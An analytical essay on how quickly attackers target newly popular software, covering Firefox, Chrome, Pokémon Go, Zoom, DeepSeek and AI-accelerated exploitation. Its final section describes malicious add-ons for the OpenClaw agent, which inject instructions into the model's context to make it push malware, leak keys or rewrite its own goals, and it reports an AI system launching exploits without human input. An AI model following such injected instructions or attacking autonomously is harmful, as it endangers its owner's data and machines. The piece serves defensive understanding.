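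Snifula affected few people, and Symantec knew of only a handful of cases in the first week. Attackers had already targeted Firefox before Snifula. eWeek reported that, of the browser attacks Symantec detected in the first half of 2006, it classified 20% as targeting Firefox, 47% as targeting Internet Explorer and 31% as targeting several browsers at once. In the second half of the year, Internet Explorer's share rose to over 77% (Softpedia's *Internet Explorer Security Will Ultimately Fail Miserably*). Browsers' market shares changed far less in those six months, so these percentages mostly reflect which exploits were popular or how Symantec classified the attacks.

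Internet Explorer remained the main target for years. Krebs on Security (2012) calculated that attackers exploited critical, unpatched flaws in it for at least 89 days in a 19-month period, while Firefox and Chrome users had no comparable exposure.

### The honeymoon period

Researchers found flaws in Firefox within weeks, but flaws in new software often take longer to find. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined how long it takes for the first flaw to become public. The researchers matched 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, the Mac's operating system, Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari, to more than 30,000 flaws made public between January 1999 and January 2008. They included only flaws for which somebody had demonstrated a practical exploit.

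For each release, they compared two waits. The first is the honeymoon period, which runs from the release to the first publicly known exploitable flaw. The second runs from that flaw to the next one. Dividing the first by the second gives the honeymoon ratio:

honeymoon ratio = (days from release to first flaw) / (days from first flaw to second flaw)

For security flaws, the first wait was longer than the second in 431 of the 700 releases (62%). The median honeymoon was 110 days, and individual cases ranged from one day to more than three years. The median ratio was 1.54 for all releases and 1.8 for major ones. Engineers who study ordinary bugs would expect a ratio below 1, because users report the obvious faults soon after a release and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

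If flaws came to light at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be the longer one in half of all releases, rather than 62%, and the median ratio would be 1. Chance would almost never produce 431 out of 700, so the effect is real if the releases are independent. But many of them are successive versions of the same product and share much of their code, so the sample is effectively smaller than 700. By this measure, 38% of releases had no honeymoon.

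In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected earlier versions. Those flaws were probably hard to find, since nobody had found them in the earlier versions. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code. Reusing code therefore shortened the honeymoon, although programmers usually consider old code safer because it has survived years of use.

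Clark and colleagues attribute this pattern to familiarity. To find a flaw in an unfamiliar program, people must first learn how it works. That knowledge, and any tools they build along the way, make the second flaw easier to find. Attackers have a head start on old code because they have already studied it. The researchers also mention a different mechanism, in which the first flaw suggests the product is weak and draws more people to examine it.

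Familiarity is a convincing reason, but the data can't separate it from popularity. A new release starts with few users and usually gains more over the following months, so the reward for finding a flaw rises as people learn the code well enough to find one. The study's comparison of Windows versions has the same problem. Windows XP had 28 publicly known flaws in its first year but 119 when it was six years old and its successor, Vista, was new. By then researchers knew XP well, but it also had an enormous number of users. The finding about reused code could also reflect either familiarity or popularity, since a flaw in shared code lets an attacker reach users of both the old and new versions.

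Some releases went out with flaws that were already public in an earlier version. Taking these flaws into account reduced the median honeymoon from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0, the value expected from chance. This further weakens the case for relying on a honeymoon. A maker who ships old components without fixing their known flaws can expect no grace period.

The study measured when flaws became public, not when attacks began. Firefox had many public flaws in its first months but almost no attacks, so its honeymoon ended more than a year before its attack delay did. Conversely, a few attackers could exploit a product during its honeymoon by using a flaw that nobody else has noticed.

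### From Flash to Chrome

Attackers can also target software that all browsers run, so they don't have to choose between them. For many years that software was Adobe's Flash Player, a plug-in that displayed video and games on web pages. According to Loeb (2016), Symantec found that four of the five most exploited zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the maker has a fix) of 2015 were in Flash. Flash let attackers reuse the same work on several platforms, as Java had for Flashback's operators on the Mac.

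Chrome, meanwhile, appeared to be almost untouched. Project Zero, a Google research team that tracks zero-days, recorded none for Chrome from 2015 to 2018. It then recorded two in 2019, eight in 2020 and 14 in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Attempts to Explain Surge in Chrome Zero-Day Exploitation*. Google gave four explanations on its security blog:

- **Openness.** Browser makers used to keep quiet when they learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw, and most now announce it.
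- **Attackers' choice of target.** SecurityWeek gives two reasons. Flash had gone, so attackers turned to the browser itself. Microsoft had also rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium, the open-source code underlying Chrome, so one flaw could now serve against both.
- **Longer chains.** Stronger defences meant that an attacker often needed two or more flaws where one had been enough.
- **Complexity.** Browsers had taken on many functions of an operating system, and more code contains more bugs.

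Google also said that its researchers had become better at detecting attacks, and it did not believe attackers had left Chrome alone from 2015 to 2018.

Only the second explanation involves attackers following users, and its timing is plausible. Microsoft released the Chromium-based Edge in January 2020, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of that year. Under the other explanations, the count could rise without more people being attacked. For example, if every attack began to need two flaws instead of one, seven attacks would produce the 14 zero-days of 2021. The rise from zero to 14 is therefore poor evidence of how much more often attackers targeted Chrome, and the years with a count of zero are not evidence that attacks were delayed by four years.

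Chrome's main defence, Site Isolation, took years to build. Before 2015, several websites could share one process, a compartment in which the browser runs code. An attacker who took over the process through a malicious page could read a victim's data from other sites open in it. Site Isolation gave sites separate processes, so a single flaw is now almost never enough to do serious harm. Google, which described the project as "multiyear", had to redesign a browser that billions of people already used, many of them on slow computers, without making it noticeably slower.

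Single flaws are much faster to repair. Google's team fixed one, in a feature called Portals, and delivered the fix in three days. Ordinary fixes take longer to reach users, and because Chromium is open source, attackers can read a fix in the public code before users receive it. Google cut this gap from 35 days in Chrome 76 to an average of 18 days in later versions. Faster releases shorten the defence build time for a known flaw, but they can't replace a redesign such as Site Isolation, which limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet.

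### How AI has changed the timing

Once a flaw is public, the only delay left is the time attackers need to turn it into an attack. Symantec (2005) reported that in the first half of 2005, exploit code appeared an average of 6.0 days after a flaw was disclosed. Makers took an average of 54 days to publish a patch, so exploit code was available for about 48 days before the patch.

The security company Rapid7 found that flaws entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws a median of five days after disclosure in 2025, down from 8.5 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Flaws normally enter the catalogue after attacks have started, so the typical attack on these flaws began less than five days after disclosure. Symantec's figure of six days is not directly comparable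 because it measures the time to the release of exploit code, which criminals may never use.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, according to Analytics Drift. On average, attacks began a week before the patch existed. A few zero-days exploited long before they were patched can produce such a mean. If attackers exploit four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it, the mean is minus seven, although four of the five attacks came after the patch. The figure is a good reason not to rely on patching alone, but it is a poor measure of how quickly a typical attacker works.

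Google's figures for 2026 are more informative because they separate zero-days from other exploited flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. Subtracting them shows that exploitation of flaws that were already public nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to seven. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patched program with the old version than to look for new flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and Mandiant had found an AI system exploiting patched flaws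 without human input, and even Chrome's 18-day gap is long against attackers who work this way.

Defenders have used AI mainly to find flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

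When the number of published flaws doubles and the share exploited stays steady, the number exploited also roughly doubles. Other catalogues show smaller increases in exploited flaws. Google's monthly average rose by about 70%. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that CISA's catalogue grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while the number of published flaws rose 105%. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total even if the software hasn't changed. The 1.4% is therefore a rough figure, and the share can be far lower. For example, attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release.

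The flaw totals and exploitation times don't measure the honeymoon, because neither starts from a product's release. But if familiarity with a product ends the honeymoon, AI should shorten it, because a model can study an unfamiliar program much faster than a person can. Early problems are most likely to come from reused code, although that may improve. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat-research unit, expect the surge in flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. A product built later on the repaired components would inherit fewer flaws.

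That benefit depends on people installing the repairs, and they are still slow to do so. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, October 2026) reported that flaws attackers were already known to exploit took a median of 87 days to patch. Firefox's makers had 20 months before the first serious malware arrived, but the makers of a new product with a known flaw may have less than a week. Their users may take three months to install the fix.

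## Pokémon Go, Zoom and DeepSeek, which grew within weeks

Firefox gained its users over many months, whereas Pokémon Go, Zoom and DeepSeek gained mass audiences within days or weeks. Attackers targeted all three within about a month, and two of them within about two days. They did not have to find a flaw in any of the products.

### Pokémon Go, July 2016

Niantic released Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players hunt for virtual creatures in real places, in Australia and New Zealand on 4 July 2016 and in the United States on 6 July, while players elsewhere had to wait. At 09:19 UTC on 7 July, someone uploaded a doctored copy of the Android version to an online repository of malicious files, according to Proofpoint's *DroidJack Uses Side-Load…It's Super Effective! Backdoored Pokemon GO Android App Found* (2016). That was less than 72 hours after the first launch and little more than a day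 after the American one, though the counterfeiter may have finished the copy earlier.

The copy contained DroidJack, a tool for controlling someone else's Android phone. It could read and send text messages, record audio and copy the owner's contacts and browsing history. The counterfeiter didn't have to write this tool. SecurityWeek's *Backdoored Pokemon GO App Infects Android Devices* traces DroidJack to a legitimate 2013 app for controlling a PC from a phone, and gives the price of a lifetime licence in 2014 as $210. Proofpoint's researchers compared the copy with the real game and found three added pieces of code, one still bearing DroidJack's name. The start screen was identical to the real one. The copy was set up to send stolen data to an address from No-IP, a service that lets people run a server from an ordinary home connection.

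If an attacker earned two cents per user within reach, as in the hypothetical example given earlier, a new DroidJack licence would pay for itself at 10,500 users. An attacker who already owned the tool would need almost no users to break even.

The region-by-region launch helped the counterfeiter find victims, because it left millions of people who had read about the game with no legitimate way to get it. Android phones blocked apps from outside the official store unless the owner changed a setting called "unknown sources". Proofpoint cites articles in The Guardian, Wired's British edition and Ars Technica, among others, on how to get the game early from unofficial sites, and one of them explained how to change the setting. A staged release, which opens a product to users in steps, normally limits how many people a fault can harm, but anyone planning one by region also has to consider the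 people who can't get the product yet.

There is no evidence that this copy infected anyone. SecurityWeek used "infects" in its headline but said further down that nobody had seen the copy in live attacks. Six weeks after the launch, Proofpoint's *Pokémon GO Mobile App Threats Are Also Social* (2016) repeated that the company had never detected it in the wild. The server the copy reported to was not accepting connections when the researchers examined it. The copy is therefore good evidence of how quickly someone could make a counterfeit, but not of how quickly criminals made money from one.

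Fakes that were easy to install soon followed. On 16 July, *Malicious Pokémon Go Fakes Infiltrate Google Play Store* (Morris, 2016) reported that the security company ESET had found several in Google's own store. One, Pokemon Go Ultimate, froze the phone until the owner took out the battery. After the restart, it ran in the background and clicked on advertisements to earn money. Others promised cheats or free items and tried to sign people up for expensive, worthless services. Google had apparently removed these apps by then, but a search that morning still found several others with names like "Install Pokémon Go".

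Later fakes may have reached many more people. Proofpoint examined 543 social media accounts related to Pokémon Go and judged 167 of them fraudulent, including 44 that linked to downloads. In September 2016 it described a modified iPhone version of the game that offered free cheats. The app could bypass Apple's store because it had a fraudulent enterprise certificate, a credential meant for companies that install their own apps on employees' phones. People had downloaded it more than 12 million times from one unofficial store. Proofpoint advised treating it as malware but did not yet know what harm it had done.

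If the surge began with the American release, the attack delay was about a day for the DroidJack copy and at most ten days for the fakes in Google's store. The defence build time depends on the protection. Android already blocked unofficial apps before the game came out, but many players switched the block off. The best figure for a repair by Niantic concerns a mistake in the game, not an attack. Early versions obtained too much access to players' Google accounts. Within six weeks of the launch, all but 4% of the copies on the business devices that Proofpoint surveyed had the fix.

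### Zoom, spring 2020

Zoom's surge came from the pandemic. On 1 April 2020 its chief executive, Eric Yuan, wrote that the video-call service had at most about 10 million daily meeting participants at the end of December 2019 and more than 200 million in March. Zoom's figures overstate the number of people, since someone who attends three meetings in a day can count three times. But both use the same measure, so a twentyfold rise in about three months is credible. More than 90,000 schools had accepted Zoom's offer of help with teaching online. Yuan admitted that the company had built Zoom mainly for large institutions with their own IT staff and had not foreseen that everyone would use it.

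The best-known attack was Zoombombing, in which intruders join a meeting to disrupt it and harass the participants. An intruder needed only the meeting's link or number and, for some meetings, a password, and did not need malware or any knowledge of how Zoom worked.

In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) studied how intruders got these details. They collected posts from the first seven months of 2020 that linked to any of ten meeting services. They found 434 threads with such links on 4chan, an anonymous forum with a history of organised harassment, and 12,077 tweets, 3,510 of them in English, in a random 1% sample of Twitter. The researchers then read the threads and the English tweets to decide which ones called for an attack, counting doubtful cases as harmless. They agreed perfectly on the test items that several of them had labelled separately. They identified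 123 threads and 95 tweets as calls for an attack.

Most of these calls came from insiders, people with a right to attend the meeting. The researchers attributed 86 of the 123 threads (70%) and 78 of the 95 tweets (82%) to them. Online classes were the target of 74% of the threads and 59% of the tweets, so the typical insider was probably a student inviting strangers into a lesson. Over 90% of the calls on both sites were for a meeting already in progress. On 4chan, 79% of the threads that drew a reply got it within ten minutes, which left defenders almost no time to notice a call and warn the teacher.

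The finding about insiders is stronger for 4chan than for Twitter. The researchers treated a post as an insider's if it used words such as "my teacher", suggested a false name that would get past the host, or included the meeting's password. The password is weak evidence because a Zoom link can contain it, so a stranger who copied such a link from a public page would share the password too. Without that criterion, at least 66 of the 123 threads would still count as insiders', but perhaps only 19 of the 95 tweets. The percentages also cover only public calls for attacks, because the study left out intruders who acted alone, including any who guessed meeting numbers. Many of the calls came to nothing, as 46 of the 100 threads that began with an invitation to attack received no reply.

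Ling and colleagues observe that services with more users attracted more calls to disrupt their meetings. Zoom had 129 such calls and Google Meet 66, while several smaller services had none. But Cisco's Webex had only ten, even though it had about 324 million users and Zoom about 300 million. For every million users, Zoom drew about 14 times as many calls as Webex. Webex was aimed at businesses, whose employees have more to lose by disrupting a meeting than a bored pupil does. For attacks that earn no money, who uses a product can matter more than how many people use it.

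Zoom also had flaws of its own, and its new fame led researchers and journalists to look for them. Arizona State University's notice *April 1, 2020* (2020) lists the changes that Yuan announced. Zoom had removed a Facebook component from its iPhone app, a feature that let hosts monitor participants' attention, and an app that connected Zoom with LinkedIn's sales service. It had also clarified how its encryption worked and made various fixes. These changes addressed problems with privacy and Zoom's design, but Zoombombing did not depend on those problems, because a pupil could still share a meeting link after they were corrected.

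On 1 April Zoom stopped work for 90 days on every feature unrelated to privacy, safety or security, and moved all its engineers to those areas. Zoom (2020) announced on 8 April that it had formed a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, as an adviser. By the next day, hosts had a Security button for locking a meeting or controlling what participants could do, as Tang (2020) told users at the University of Hong Kong in *Overview of Recent Updates to Zoom*. By 15 April, passwords and waiting rooms were on by default for free users and for subscribers with a single licence, according to a Zoom report relayed by Calderon-Serrano (2020) in *ZOOM 90-Day Security Plan Progress Report*.

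At the end of the 90 days, Yuan counted over 100 new features, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*. They included stronger encryption for free and paying users, a way to report abusive participants, and default limits on screen sharing. Zoom had not yet published the report it had promised on governments' requests for data (TechRadar, *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*).

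The attack delay was about a month at most. American universities began to move their classes online in the week of 2 March. Ling and colleagues found hardly any Zoombombing before then, and by 1 April Yuan was explaining how to deter it. The defence build time for passwords and waiting rooms was two weeks or less from the start of the freeze. Zoom could move this fast because it had already built these protections, as Microsoft had with the firewall it left switched off in Windows XP. Zoom also ran the service itself, so it could change everyone's settings without waiting for them to install an update.

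However, the new defaults worked mainly against outsiders. Insiders posted the password along with the link, and did so more often later in the study. Waiting rooms helped more, but some insiders told intruders which classmates' names to use. Ling and colleagues conclude that the effective defence is a personal link for each participant, which nobody else can use once that participant has joined. Zoom and Webex already offered such links, but hosts had to turn them on and participants had to log in. Calls for attacks fell in June 2020, but most had targeted classes, so the school holidays explain the fall at least as well as Zoom's changes do.

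### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, announced its free chatbot app on 15 January 2025. Five days later it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. On 27 January the app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek limits registrations amid large scale cyberattack* (2025). The ranking gives the surge a clear date, though it doesn't show how many people used the app. Within days, criminals were imitating DeepSeek, other attackers were flooding its servers with traffic, and researchers were finding security flaws, though news reports often failed to distinguish between the three.

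| Date (2025) | Event | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 3–13 January | Suspicious traffic reaches DeepSeek's servers on several days | Suspected attack on the service |
| 20 January | A flood of traffic hits the chat service on the day of R1's release | Attack on the service |
| 26 January | Mass registration of lookalike web addresses begins | Partly preparation for fraud |
| 27 January | The app tops the US chart, and an outage begins that evening in China | Popularity surge |
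| 28 January | DeepSeek limits registrations just after midnight in China | Response to an attack |
| 29 January | Wiz publishes its discovery of an open database | Researchers' finding |
| 29 January | Two counterfeit software packages appear | Attack on users |
| 30 January | Cyble describes fake sites that empty cryptocurrency wallets | Attack on users |
| 6 February | Experts publish weaknesses in the app's encryption | Researchers' finding |
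| 8 February | DeepSeek marks the outage as resolved | End of the outage |

The traffic floods were distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a service more traffic than it can handle. According to XLab, a Chinese security laboratory cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), the attackers mainly used reflection from 20 January. They sent small requests to other companies' servers with DeepSeek's address as the sender, so the servers sent larger replies to DeepSeek. Such traffic is fairly easy to filter out. On 27 January the attackers switched to requests that imitated ordinary visitors, which are harder to block without turning away customers.

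NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) independently recorded similar floods. DeepSeek moved its services to a new network address on 28 January, and the attacks followed that afternoon. NSFOCUS, also a Chinese security company, took this as a sign of a highly professional team, although anyone can look up a website's current address. On 30 January XLab saw two botnets, networks of hijacked machines, join in. Both were regularly hired out (Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*). Both companies suggested that rivals or foreign states might be behind the attacks. They relied mostly on the location of the attacking machines, which is weak evidence of who controls them.

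The attacks may not have caused the whole outage. In DeepSeek's log (2025), the trouble began at 21:33 China time on 27 January, and the notice about "large-scale malicious attacks" followed at 00:19. CyberScoop reported that DeepSeek first said it was pausing new registrations, then quickly changed this to a warning that registration might be slow. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media UK that DeepSeek might simply have lacked the capacity for so many genuine users. His suspicion is reasonable because, although two companies saw the attacks and they were therefore real, those that NSFOCUS recorded on the developer interface lasted 35 minutes on average, while DeepSeek had problems on and off for 12 days.

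Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found the exposed database when they examined DeepSeek because it was in the news. They listed about 30 of its public web addresses, checked them for unusual open connections and within minutes reached a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and anyone could take full control of it. Wiz announced the finding on 29 January (Fortune, 2025). It reported no theft, but its search was simple enough that a criminal could have done the same. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, so the database may have been open for three weeks.

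Krebs on Security's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek AI App* (2025) also describes weaknesses that researchers found. The app contained fixed encryption keys and sent some data unencrypted.

The clearest attack on users came through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library from which programmers install code. Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* (2025) reports that someone published the package deepseeek, with an extra "e", at 15:52 UTC on 29 January, using an account that had been idle since 2023. A second package, deepseekai, followed 20 minutes later. Both copied information about the user and the computer, along with settings that often include passwords and access keys. Comments in the code suggested that the attacker had used an AI assistant to write it.

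Positive Technologies, which scans new packages automatically, alerted PyPI's administrators. They blocked both packages at 16:21, less than 29 minutes after the first one appeared. PyPI recorded 222 downloads before the packages were removed, but probably few people lost data. Only 18 of the downloads came through pip, the program people normally use to install packages, and those users would have lost data only if they ran the package's command.

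Other criminals went after investors and cryptocurrency owners. Cyble's *DeepSeek’s Growing Influence Sparks a Surge in Frauds and Phishing Attacks* (2025) found copies of DeepSeek's website with a button for connecting a cryptocurrency wallet. The button led to a code, and scanning it gave the criminals access to the wallet. Other sites sold a "DeepSeek" token that buyers could not resell, or offered shares in DeepSeek, which wasn't selling any. Cyble also found samples of the Mac infostealer AMOS with file names that began with "DeepSeek".

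The number of such sites is uncertain. ABTdomain's *Analysis of newly registered deepseek domains across multiple TLDs* (2025) counted 3,474 web addresses containing "deepseek" registered after 20 January. ChainCatcher's *Warning* (2025), citing a Hong Kong newspaper's account of a security report, gives 2,650 counterfeits, with mass registration starting on 26 January and peaking on 28 January. Many of these addresses may have belonged to speculators who hoped to resell them. The researcher Dominic Alvieri, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Fake DeepSeek Sites Used for Credential Phishing, Crypto Theft, Scams*, had seen well over 50 active fake sites and more than a thousand addresses that seemed to be waiting for use. A count of addresses therefore exaggerates the number of attacks, much as a count of advisories does.

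The attack delay, measured from 27 January, was two days for the counterfeit packages, the first malicious items whose exact time is known. If some of the addresses registered on 26 January were meant for fraud, criminals were preparing before the app reached the top of the chart. The traffic floods came even earlier, but they targeted the company's servers rather than its users.

DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz's warning and took 12 days to end the outage, but there was no comparable fix for the fake sites. Kaspersky later found more groups of these sites, some with DeepSeek model names in their addresses, that offered a nonexistent DeepSeek program and delivered an infostealer instead (Securelist, 2025).

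### Why counterfeits arrive first

Counterfeiters can attack a product's users without studying the product, so they have no honeymoon period to wait out. Snifula's creator had to write a data-stealing add-on that worked inside Firefox, whereas deepseeek's creator needed only DeepSeek's name.

Some counterfeiters have most of a fake site ready before the product it imitates exists. DomainTools' *Scams and Malicious Domains Emerging from Breaking News* (2025) looked for fraudulent sites connected with major news stories of early 2025, including DeepSeek, the Los Angeles fires and the trade war. Sites about unrelated stories shared designs, wording and hosting, which suggests that the same people ran them and changed only the subject. Such a group could exploit a newly famous AI tool by making the same change. The rewards can be large. DomainTools cites a report that fake DeepSeek coins reached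 a market value of more than $46 million before their promoters cashed out, although this is not the amount that buyers lost.

Counterfeits also have more possible victims than other attacks, because they can reach anyone who has heard of a product and wants it, while an exploit or an add-on can reach only people who already use it. Shortages add to this group. Pokémon Go was unavailable in most countries when the DroidJack copy appeared, and DeepSeek was limiting sign-ups on the day registrations of lookalike addresses peaked. Press coverage of DeepSeek was also intense that day, so the shortage may have had little to do with the peak.

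These short delays partly reflect how closely security companies watch famous products. Someone was bound to look for a fake Pokémon Go in the first week, whereas a fake of a lesser-known product could circulate for months before anyone reported it. The delay for an ordinary product may look longer than it is. It may also be longer in reality, because criminals follow the same headlines as researchers.

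A delay of a day or two gives a maker too little time to build a defence after the surge has begun. PyPI could block the DeepSeek packages within half an hour because Positive Technologies was already scanning everything people uploaded. DeepSeek had prepared a little too. When DeepSeek (2025) announced its app, 12 days before the surge, it told people to download it only from official channels. The warning took almost no effort, but it was of little use to people who came across a fake before they found the announcement.

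## Malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent

The criminals who imitated DeepSeek had to lure people to fake websites or wait for them to mistype a package name. In January 2026, attackers had an easier route to OpenClaw users, because almost anyone could publish add-ons in its store, ClawHub, where users went to find them.

### How an add-on reaches the model and the computer

OpenClaw links a language model, such as Claude or GPT, to the computer it runs on. Its owner sends a request through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging service, and a component called the gateway passes it to the model. The model can answer in words or with a tool call, a structured request to run a command, open a file or control a browser. OpenClaw carries out the call, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. Owners can confine commands to a container, a sealed-off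 environment on the same machine. Commands run outside a container have full access to the machine's files and programs, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

An add-on is a folder built around a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) stress that the instructions describe how to reach a goal and are not a program; the model decides which tools to call. When a session begins, OpenClaw places the instructions in the model's context, the text the model takes into account when it answers. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not check add-ons for tampering and gave the model no way to tell a stranger's instructions from the owner's. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, including OpenClaw, mixed trusted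 and untrusted text in this way.

A malicious author can hide harmful code in an add-on's scripts or instruct the model to run a command. Most of the early attackers used a simpler trick, writing that the add-on needed another program. The agent repeated this to its owner, who installed the malware by hand. OpenClaw checks the commands its agent runs, but it cannot control what owners type themselves.

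### Growth from November 2025 to April 2026

OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, drew only modest attention in its first two months. The table combines star counts from *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), Palo Alto Networks and Fortune, and adds the size of the store as measured by the security company Koi (2026).

| Date (2026) | GitHub stars | Add-ons on ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Over 85,000 | |
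| 1 February | | 2,857 |
| Early February | Over 145,000 | |
| 16 February | | Over 10,700 |
| 24 February | 224,000 | |
| 3 March | 250,829 | |
| 24 March | 335,000 | |
| Late April | Over 360,000 | |

On 3 March OpenClaw overtook React, a programming library, as the software project with the most stars on GitHub. Growth picked up again that month because of a craze in China, then fell below 1,000 stars a day.

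Installations are hard to count because the software runs on users' own machines. The store's growth is better evidence of real use than stars are, at least among people who write add-ons. Koi's two figures work out to about 520 new add-ons a day in the first half of February. The security company Snyk also saw daily submissions rise from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

The start of the surge is less certain, but it was more likely around 22 January than 29 January, the date Li and colleagues give. By 29 January, when Steinberger gave the project its current name, Palo Alto Networks had counted over 85,000 stars, gained in about a week. Li and colleagues also date ClawHub's debut to 29 January, although attackers had published malicious add-ons there two days earlier.

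### The first attacks, day by day

On 27 January, the day Clawdbot was renamed Moltbot, someone published a malicious add-on with the misspelt name polymarket-traiding-bot. It claimed to automate bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. OpenSourceMalware recorded version 1.0.1, so an earlier one may have existed. Two more malicious add-ons followed on 28 January and another on 29 January. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 over the three days, including those without an exact date. The attack delay was about five days, measured from 22 January.

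Publishing on ClawHub required only a file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old, a rule that *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says made attacks easy. If the rule was already in force on 27 January, the first attacker's account must have existed by 20 January, before the surge. The attacker may not have foreseen the surge, since criminals can keep old accounts in stock, and a one-week waiting period is a weak defence against those who do.

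A much larger wave followed from 31 January to 2 February, most of it from a single account, hightower6eu. The account's owner repeatedly uploaded the same few add-ons with random letters at the end of their names, including 28 versions of one called auto-updater. In the first wave, the attackers told users to install a program called AuthTool. In the second, the program usually had a name based on OpenClaw, which the agent had adopted as its name only two days before that wave began.

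Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 add-ons then in the store. Yomtov judged 341 of them malicious, of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc and disclosed it on 1 February, five days after the first malicious add-on appeared.

Roughly half of the add-ons in Koi's list were presented as tools for cryptocurrency or Polymarket. Others were presented as tools for summarising YouTube videos, following share prices or keeping the owner's software up to date, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Their documentation was long and looked professional. In the first wave it ran to 500–700 lines, with prominent warnings that the add-on would not work without a certain extra program. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious add-ons from ClawHub and found a false requirement of this kind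 in 607 of them (86.3%).

Mac users who installed the extra program received AMOS, the infostealer that other criminals had distributed under DeepSeek's name a year earlier, and Windows users received a program that recorded what they typed. The add-on itself contained almost nothing that an antivirus program could recognise. When VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one of hightower6eu's add-ons, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus engine on VirusTotal's malware-scanning service had flagged it.

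In early 2026, criminals mainly used ClawHub as a new way to distribute malware they already had, and only a few add-ons carried out attacks specific to AI agents. One in Koi's list, disguised as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw kept its secret keys and sent the contents to an outside address. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes another that planted text in the agent's memory. Two add-ons in *MalSkillBench* rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals.

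### Why the counts range from 49 to 1,184

Published counts of the malicious add-ons on ClawHub differ, even within the same fortnight. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives more than 230 up to 1 February. Four days later, the security company Antiy counted 1,184 in *ClawHavoc*, its analysis following up Koi's discovery.

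| Source | Date | Malicious add-ons | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | Around early February | 49 of 2,556 | "Likely malicious" when judged against a standard list of AI risks |
| Snyk | Early February | 76 | Confirmed by hand, some copies included |
| Koi | 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | Whole store, copies included |
| OpenSourceMalware | 2 February | 386 | Main count, copies included |
| Antiy | 5 February | At least 1,184 | Attributed to 12 accounts |
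| Koi | 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 | Continued scanning |

Most of the gap between *ClawdPwned* and Koi comes from copies. Excluding malicious add-ons, *ClawdPwned* has 2,507 and Koi has 2,516, so the two audits probably covered nearly the same store apart from the mass uploads. The *ClawdPwned* sample may date from just before hightower6eu's copies appeared or just after they were removed. *ClawdPwned* also defined malicious more broadly in one respect, counting an add-on for manipulating Reddit votes.

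Snyk's figure of 76 is low because it is not an estimate of the total. *Technical Report* (2026), which describes the method, says the researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged.

Antiy's figure of 1,184 is harder to reconcile with the others. It is higher than the 824 that Koi reported 11 days later, when the store was bigger. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that one account was responsible for 677 of Antiy's total, which leaves 507 for the other eleven accounts. In OpenSourceMalware's main count, all the accounts other than hightower6eu had 32 between them. Extra copies from the largest publisher therefore can't explain all of the difference. Antiy may have included add-ons that ClawHub had already deleted, or counted versions separately. Koi's figures are safer to quote because Koi also reported the size of the store.

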